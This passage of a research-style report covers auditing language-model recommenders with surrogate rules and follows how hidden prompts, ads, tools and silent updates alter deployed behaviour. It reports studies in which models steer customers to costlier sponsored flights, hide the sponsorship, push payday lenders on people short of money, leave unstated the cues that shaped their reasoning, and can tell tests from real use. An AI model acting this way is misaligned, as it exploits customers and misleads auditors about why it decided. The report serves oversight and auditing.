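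Real shopping agents seem closer to B, at least in part. In the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, telling the agents to ignore position had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured the second product in the top row, which is odd if it was treating the order as a quality ranking.

### What an auditor can say without knowing the reasons

A defender of surrogates can reply that the argument at the start of this section sets too high a standard. An auditor can say that the output depends on a feature without making any claim about reasons. The output depends on position if changing a hotel's position, with everything else held constant, changes its chance of being picked. Tests with shuffled lists show that this is true of both assistants. A hotel owner who loses bookings for being listed fifth has a complaint whatever the model's reasons, and so does a loan applicant whose chances fall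 when only the ethnic group on the form changes.

This reply is right, and it covers much of what auditors want. Some studies already limit their claims in this way. Wang and colleagues offer their rock-paper-scissors programs only as hypotheses about behaviour. An auditor doing the same would replace "the model uses this rule" with "on inputs like these, the model's choice depends strongly on position and hardly at all on price", which held-out tests and randomised queries can support.

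Reasons still matter when conditions change, when a model needs repair, and when intent is in question. If a site starts explaining its sort order, for example, assistant A's recommendations will change but B's will not. Evidence of intent may lie outside the model. The invented lender's model might reject newcomers because somebody put that instruction in the system prompt, or because it picked up the pattern from its training data. The surrogate would be the same in both cases, but a regulator would probably treat the company very differently. Finding out which happened means reading the company's prompts and emails, because a better-fitting rule would not distinguish the two.

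### Rudin's case against explaining closed models

Rudin goes further and recommends replacing opaque models with ones that are readable from the start when decisions are serious. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. If a surrogate matches the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a reader can't tell which ones.

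Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but she reports that a three-rule model based only on age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. The long questionnaire also makes data-entry errors likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries contain at least one mistake.

The same argument applies to some uses of language models. If a travel site receives its hotels as a table of prices and ratings, and the five-line program from the start of this report recommends hotels as good as the language model's, the site should run the program instead. The argument applies less well to a model that reads emails or medical notes, because a short program is unlikely to do that job. It also doesn't help customers, journalists or regulators, who have no say in the choice of model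 and have to study whichever one the company uses.

Rudin also suggests, more modestly, calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. An auditor who makes claims only about how predictions depend on features could adopt these terms without changing those claims.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez (2024) defends a larger role for surrogates. He compares rule lists and small decision trees to toy models in science, such as Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume. Toy models leave out nearly everything but still help people understand. Two other philosophers, Will Fleisher and Emily Sullivan, have also argued that a surrogate can be a useful idealisation even though parts of it are false.

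Páez notes that in science, the toy model and the detailed model both describe something in the world, such as a gas. A surrogate instead describes another model, which may be little more than a collection of useful correlations. People can therefore learn from the surrogate how the opaque model behaves without learning anything about creditworthiness or disease. Páez also limits his defence to cases where the features represent things that users recognise.

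The comparison with Boyle's law works only if people know where the simplification fails. Physicists know that the law becomes inaccurate at high pressure, so they don't use it there. But a fidelity of 97% doesn't show where a surrogate fails. The surrogate may be a good idealisation if its errors are spread thinly over all applicants. If the errors all involve newcomers, as in the invented lender's case, it is misleading about the people who most need an accurate account. So the philosophers' defence is reasonable for a surrogate whose failures somebody has looked for and described. Without that work, Rudin's worry is reasonable.

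### Programs in place of attention heads

Researchers with access to a model's weights can test a program more directly by putting it inside the network. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) does this with attention heads. A language model contains many heads, arranged in layers. For each token in a text, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and passes along information from them in proportion to those weights. One head might put most of its weight on the previous word, another on the first token in the text.

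Claude Sonnet 4 received summaries of a head's weights on example stories and wrote Python programs to reproduce them from the text alone. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight the head gives to token $j$ when it processes token $i$, and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the program's version, the match is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a head splits its weight 0.8 to 0.2 between two words and the program splits it 0.6 to 0.4, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. With the best available program for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. All three are small by current standards.

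For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Some programs may be general enough to describe many heads. The result also means that the head a program was written for is a poor guide to which heads it describes, and that a search through hundreds of programs will tend to find a good match for almost anything.

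Hayes and colleagues then replaced the heads' weights with the programs' output while the model ran, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. This is much better evidence than a match score, because the rest of the network has to run on the programs' output.

The researchers compared the programs with two alternatives. When they replaced heads with programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced, so the choice of program matters. When they removed the heads' contribution instead, GPT-2 and Llama-3B did worse than with the programs. But for TinyLlama, removal and replacement were equally harmless until about a quarter of the heads had been removed or replaced. Many of those heads may contribute so little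 that any mild substitute would do. Without the removal test, the TinyLlama result would have seemed to show that the programs worked.

The method is still a long way from explaining a recommendation. A program for one head describes where the head gets its information but not what it passes on, which the network still computes. To find out why a model picked a hotel, someone would have to combine many such programs and work out the other parts of the network too.

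### Reasons that the model writes down

People without access to a model's weights can at least read what it writes. *SUVA* audits both a model's final decisions and the reasoning it writes before reaching them. It tested eight language models in standard economic games, which test traits such as generosity. The models showed some concern for others as well as self-interest, and they responded to reciprocity and group identity.

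Such an audit can distinguish models that make the same choice but give different reasons. In the hotel example, assistant A might write that the list is probably sorted by rating. Whether such a stated reason helps depends on how often the written reasoning includes the factor that actually changed the answer.

Researchers can measure this by adding a known influence to the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint that pointed to an answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning should mention it. The share of such cases in which it did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier work found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Acknowledgment rates also varied with the kind of hint. When the hint played on sycophancy,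 the tendency to go along with an answer somebody suggests, models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it.

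Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to that of a personal assistant. They gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. The clue was either in the user's message or in a document that a tool returned, and it was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. The researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the clue.

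Of all answers to prompts with a clue, the share that follows the preference without stating that decision is

$$\text{unstated}=f\,(1-v)$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $v$ is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and a fifth of those say so, 40% follow it without saying so.

In all 15 models, $v$ was lower for clues in documents than for clues in the user's message, and lower for raw material than for summaries. The gap between message and document ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The unstated share was also higher for documents in every model, and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. If an assistant reads a user's inbox before recommending a flight, its written reasoning may therefore be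 least informative about how the emails affected the recommendation, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

Reasoning that doesn't mention following the clue may sometimes be accurate, though, because the model may have matched the clue by coincidence. Each question appeared with clues for both sides, so a model that took a side regardless of the clue would match it half the time, and pooled over the models, $f$ was between 43% and 58% in every condition. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the model stayed uncommitted without a clue, but some of those matches could still be coincidences.

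### Asking for the weights

An experimenter can also ask a model directly how much each feature counts. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers can be accurate. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 invented agents, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each agent had random weights on five attributes, such as ceiling height. The models saw 50 of each agent's choices but never the weights.

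Next, the researchers had the models make new choices and fitted a logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were now using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report those weights. The reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the untrained versions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports weren't just guesses about what most people want. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, and it also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models.

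A correlation of 0.75 means that the reports account for a little over half the variation in the fitted weights. They can therefore suggest features worth testing, especially ones an auditor hadn't thought of. But the "actual" weights in this comparison come from a surrogate, so a match shows only that two descriptions of the behaviour agree, and both could be paramorphic in Hoffman's sense. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models examine their own workings, since learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth correctly.

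*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) builds a surrogate from the model's stated reasons. The model classifies a text, such as a film review, and reports a probability, a list of reasons and a weight for each reason. The software changes the weights slightly, sends them back with the same text and reasons, and prompts the model for a new probability. After many repetitions, it fits a linear equation that relates the weights to the probabilities.

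The equations fit only moderately well. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average $R^2$ was 0.42 on film reviews, 0.38 on prompts that only look harmful and 0.17 on hate speech. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 0.23 and 0.26 on all three. On average, a linear response to the weights therefore explained less than half of the variation in the reported probabilities.

Even a perfect fit would not show that the stated reasons produced the original answer. Suppose assistant B picks the first hotel and claims that location was the main reason. If a new prompt tells B to give location less weight, B may well report less confidence in its pick, even if location did not influence the original choice. Chen and colleagues say their method tests whether a model behaves consistently with its stated reasons, not whether those reasons caused its answer.

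### Separating rival rules

The most efficient way to choose between two rules is to test inputs on which they disagree. Such inputs are easy to find with surrogates, which take almost no compute to run. An experimenter can generate 10,000 hotel lists, run both programs on all of them and send the target model only the lists on which the programs pick different hotels.

Suppose each list has two hotels, and the model follows its own rule 90% of the time. On a list where the position rule and the price rule disagree, each pick multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the rule that predicted it. If ten such lists produce eight picks for the position rule and two for the price rule, the odds shift towards the position rule by a factor of $9^{8-2}$, or about 530,000. Lists on which the rules agree would not shift the odds, even if there were a thousand of them.

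This result would show only that the position rule is much better than the price rule. Assistants A and B would both appear to follow the position rule, because none of these lists includes information about how the site sorted it. The experimenter has to think of a rival rule before testing it, and that rule may involve something that isn't in the inputs yet.

With access to the weights, an experimenter could look for the difference inside the model. One method is to tell assistant A in one prompt that the hotels are in order of quality and in another that the order is random, then copy part of the network's activity from the first run into the second. If A goes back to picking the first hotel, that activity probably carries the information about the sort order and affects the choice. Copying activity from an unrelated prompt would be a sensible control, as removing heads was for the attention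 programs. Reading the activity without changing it would give weaker evidence. J-Miner's variables predicted answers but were not shown to cause them, and Laubrock's probes found information inside models that the models used incorrectly in their answers.

Experiments inside the model are also the only way to distinguish rules like Hoffman's two formulas, which agree on every input that can occur. The difference does not matter to somebody who only wants to predict the model's answers. It could matter if the company trained the model further, because two networks that compute the same answers in different ways may change differently.

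## Whether a rule found in a test holds in the deployed service

Researchers usually test a language model by sending prompts through its provider's programming interface (API). Customers use a service built around the model that adds its own system prompt, retrieved documents, tools, customer data and filters. Any of these can change the answer a customer sees, such as which hotel it recommends, even if the model's weights stay the same. The title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states the general problem.

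If an auditor knows which model a service uses, the simplest check is to send the same requests to both. If a surrogate matches the model's picks 90% of the time but the service's only 70%, something in the service has changed the rule, perhaps only a different temperature setting. The auditor has to vary the parts of the service one at a time to find the cause.

### An instruction to favour sponsors

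*Ads in AI Chatbots?*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University and the University of Washington, tested how hidden instructions change a recommendation. The researchers had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight booking site. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines and included a request, in one of three wordings, to favour them. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model received details of two economy flights with similar times, one from a sponsor at $1,200 to $1,500 and one from another airline at $500 to $699. Software drew the airlines at random, so a preference for one brand could not explain the results.

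Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time. The three wordings made no significant difference, but all three favoured the sponsors.

The prompt also described the customer, for example as a neurosurgeon or a fast-food worker. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of the others. The 15.5-point gap may not be due to income alone, because the trips differed too. The well-off customers were mostly travelling for pleasure, such as to see a concert, while the others had an urgent problem. Pairing jobs and trips at random would have separated the two effects.

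In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues stated the customer's wealth and the site's commission outright. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table*, using 100 trials for each combination. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
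| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The customer's wealth affects the rate a great deal, while the commission hardly affects it. Most of the increase comes between $500 and $5,000, and a customer with $500 can't afford the sponsored flight, so part of the rule may be a simple affordability check. But the rate rises by roughly another 20 points between $5,000 and $200,000, where every customer can afford either flight.

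Customers can't see the system prompt, and the answer often doesn't reveal it. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight. When a model brought up the sponsored one anyway, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. An auditor therefore has to look for the instruction's effect, for example by swapping the airlines' names while keeping the flights the same. If a name raises a flight's chances of being recommended in the service but not in the same model queried directly, the service probably favours that airline. If the site only recommends flights from its own search, the auditor can copy the flights it displays and send them directly to the model.

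A sentence from the customer can cancel the operator's instruction. When Maier and colleagues asked ten open-weight models to list the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. Naming price as the criterion probably caused most of the drop, since asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table lowered the share to 2.4%, although the paper's title credits the table. A surrogate fitted to customers who state no preference would mispredict the recommendations given to customers who add such a sentence.

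### Model, instruction or operator

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were only following instructions and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. It also points out, correctly, that nobody tested a deployed service. The study therefore doesn't show that any company steers its customers toward sponsored options. According to *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers note that ChatGPT's current advertisements appear outside the text of its answers.

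The first objection explains only part of the results. A model can favour a sponsor only if its input identifies the sponsor, and that information comes from the operator. But models differ in how much extra cost to the customer they accept. With the same instructions, the sponsored flight's share was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast but 28% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to View from the Wing. Wu and colleagues found an even clearer difference when they asked models to promote two payday lenders if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in at most 1% of its replies to people short of money, while every other model tested did so in more than 60%.

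The dependence on wealth is a third case. The operator's prompt included the customer's job, but the instruction to favour sponsors did not mention jobs or money. The model created that part of the rule by combining two pieces of information that the operator had supplied for other reasons.

The rule depends on both the model and its instruction. An auditor can separate their effects by changing one at a time. But the operator chooses both and can test them together before customers use them, so it can't reasonably blame the model for the result. Wu and colleagues also want websites, not only the companies that make the models, to be held responsible for what their chatbots do, because most of the models could be steered towards the customer's interests.

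Reading the system prompt wouldn't be enough to predict the rule. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the assistant to act only in the customer's best interests, sponsored recommendations from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally became more common, often exceeding 90%. An auditor who had only read the sentence would have expected the opposite. The reasoning setting matters too. When models reasoned before answering, the sponsored share rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points for well-off customers but didn't clearly change for the others.

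### Documents and tools

A retrieved document can introduce a feature that the surrogate lacks. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes an experiment led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York. They gave 12 models the same medical cases with and without a labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models selected the advertised drug 48% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it. In four cases the rate rose from 0% to 100%. The advertisements did not increase recommendations for drugs that lacked supporting evidence, so they mostly changed which reasonable treatment the models preferred.

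The researchers put the advertisement in the prompt, but a service that searches the web could retrieve a page that contains one. If the advertisement changed the answer, a surrogate fitted to symptoms and test results would miss the reason. The models' answers would not help much either, since only 30% mentioned the advertisement as a factor. If a service lists its sources, the auditor can save those pages, send them to the model with the question, and remove one page at a time to see when the answer changes.

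Tools can change the options a model chooses from. Many assistants call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined public MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, in November 2026. They confirmed advertisements from only 226 of the 101,363 open servers, or about 0.2%. They could not check servers that require a login, and their queries could not trigger every advertisement.

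Only 9.3% of the advertisements had an explicit label such as "Sponsored". In the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, all three models penalized products labelled "Sponsored", but an agent with this rule can't apply it to an unlabelled advertisement. A prediction that the agent avoids advertisements would therefore fail, even though the rule describes the agent correctly.

Pouryousef and colleagues also found that repeating a query returned nearly the same advertisements, while changing the topic or stating a wish to buy changed many of them. An auditor should therefore vary the wording of requests and record what each tool returned as well as the final answer. Otherwise, a change in the available products can look like a change in the model's preferences.

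European law already requires disclosure of some of the information an auditor would need. As Pouryousef and colleagues summarise it, Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires each advertisement to be labelled as one, and to state on whose behalf it appears and why the user sees it. The article doesn't require an audit, but a stated reason for showing an advertisement is a claim about a decision rule, which an auditor could check with randomised queries. Only 5.5% of the advertisements in the study came with an explanation of why the server had selected them.

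### User history and filters

Tests through an API usually start with an empty history. A real assistant may remember earlier conversations or read the user's email, and Priyanshu and colleagues found that such information can lead an assistant to recommend much more expensive flights. *API Benchmark Scores* cites related work in which the same prompts got different answers through the API than in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions.

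To measure how an account's history affects the answers, an auditor can create test accounts, assign each a history at random, and make the same request from all of them. The surrogate can then include history as another feature. Answers from two accounts could differ by chance, so the auditor needs several accounts with each kind of history and needs to repeat each request. Test accounts still tend to have less history than real ones. Volunteers who make the request from their own accounts would give a more realistic picture, but their histories will differ in many ways at once.

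A filter acts before or after the model. If a cooking site filtered questions with the safety judge that wrongly called a question about cutting the heads off fish harmful, that question would never reach the model. The site would then appear to have a rule against some fish recipes, even though its main model has no such rule. A travel site might similarly remove hotels that have no rooms available or no contract with it.

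An auditor can look for filters by testing options that should win easily. Suppose a hotel is the cheapest, best rated and first listed in each of 200 queries. If the model picks it nearly every time when queried directly but the service never does, something is excluding it. That could be a filter or a hidden instruction to avoid the hotel, and only the operator's records would show which. Identically worded refusals are another sign of a filter, so the auditor should count them instead of discarding them as failed queries.

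### Updates under the same name

Even if the operator changes nothing, the provider may replace the model. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) found large differences, some for the worse, between two releases each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. In the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Providers can switch an API name to a new version, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that many updates happen silently.

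Maier and colleagues suspect that an update to GPT-4o affected their results. The model recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time in their replication, compared with about 71% by their calculation in Wu and colleagues' original study. The 71% may be wrong because the calculation treats a published coefficient as log-odds. All the coefficients in that column lie between 0 and 1, so they are probably already probabilities. The original figures would then be 77% with reasoning and 100% without. GPT-4o also graded the answers in the replication, so an update could have changed the grader as well as the model under test.

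*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) makes the clearest claim of a silent update. It measured how strongly GPT-4o, as an evaluator, influenced an agent that adapts to its evaluations. The measure averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, although the model's version name included a fixed date. The paper calls an update the only plausible explanation. A software fault also seems plausible, because a program may record exact zeros when it receives no usable answer. Maier and colleagues had a similar problem. They first got a sponsored rate of 4.7% instead of about 65% because one of their grading models used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. Saved copies of the raw answers would show which explanation is right for GPT-4o.

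An auditor can look for updates by sending the same inputs again later. *RADE* (2026) defines the drift between two versions of a system as

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for input $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of inputs. For a hotel recommender, the outcome would be the hotel it picks.

To allow for chance, the auditor should subtract the share of picks that differ between two same-day runs, much as Lukassen and colleagues did with repeated prompts. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) also compared same-day runs with later ones, over 25 days. For every chatbot, scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from the same day. Possible causes include updates, news the chatbots found through web search, and changes in how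 the service routes requests.

Measured drift can be low even when the rule has changed in an important way. If a price limit moves from 150 to 160, the pick changes only on lists where a hotel priced between those values would win, and a random sample may contain few of them. The auditor should therefore test a fixed set of lists that fall close to the surrogate's thresholds, as well as a fresh random sample. Comparing the old surrogate's predictions with the new answers then shows which part of the rule has failed.

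Operators also have reason to check whether a rule still holds in their deployed service. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that, after an unannounced update, occasionally stops listing non-stop flights first. This produces no error message, so software that monitors only errors and delays won't detect it. An operator that changes its prompt and model at the same time should also test each change separately to find out which one altered the rule.

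### Inputs that differ from real requests

Randomised queries can produce lists that no customer would see, such as a luxury hotel for 40 next to a hostel for 400. A surrogate may fit those lists well and ordinary ones badly. The flight experiment offered only two flights per request, and they differed in little except price and sponsor. A real search returns dozens of flights that differ in luggage, stops and arrival time, and any of those differences could outweigh the sponsorship.

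The auditor should recover the rule from randomised inputs, then test it on a sample of real requests and report fidelity for both. If the operator won't share any requests, volunteers can supply theirs. The auditor should also report how many real requests fall outside the range of the test inputs. A price limit found with hotels priced between 50 and 300 cannot be relied on for a customer choosing among hotels at 800.

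A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that this can make the model look either better or worse than it is in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that, in all of them, probes of internal activity could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. This doesn't by itself show that the models' answers changed.

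### The contents of an audit report

Maier and colleagues tried to rebuild the flight experiment from its written description and found that details missing from the description could change a result by tens of percentage points. In one case, the grader was given the models' private reasoning. Because that reasoning repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt, the grader counted the sponsorship as disclosed, and the measured rate of concealment was 3% instead of about 96%. Results also varied by grader, with three graders putting the share of sponsored recommendations in the same 1,000 replies at 47%, 65% and 71%.

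A report on a surrogate must include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The table gives invented entries for the travel site.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and service | Full version name, temperature and reasoning setting; tested through the site's chat window with new accounts |
| Test dates | 3 to 5 March |
| Instructions | Full system prompt, or a note that the operator withheld it; exact wording of every request |
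| Input sample | 600 randomised lists and 200 real requests, with the method of selection |
| Features | Price, rating, position and brand available to the rule; photographs and distance left out |
| Reading of answers | Code that converts replies into picks; 14 refusals and 9 unclear replies |
| Selected rule | Full code; fidelity of 88% on randomised lists and 81% on real requests |
| Rejected rules | "Choose the first", 61%; "choose the cheapest", 48%; a rule with brand instead of rating, 87% |
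| Repeat test | 3 June, or earlier if the provider or operator announces a change |

The last rejected rule is the most useful to a critic. It matches the randomised lists almost as well as the selected rule but would lead to a different complaint, because a hotel can improve its rating more easily than its brand. The report should include both rules and the lists on which they disagree. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) that when several rules fit about equally well, whoever chooses among them can pick a flattering one, so somebody with no stake in the result should choose.

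If the operator withholds its system prompt, the auditor can still describe the service but can't attribute the rule to the model. If the provider gives only a general model name instead of a dated version, the test dates are the best available way to identify the model. Nobody can retrieve the old model from those dates, so the auditor should also keep the raw answers.

How often to repeat the test should depend on how quickly the service changes and how much harm a wrong rule could do. A quarterly test may be enough for hotel recommendations. A lender could test the same small set of loan applications every week and repeat the full audit when more answers change than chance would explain.
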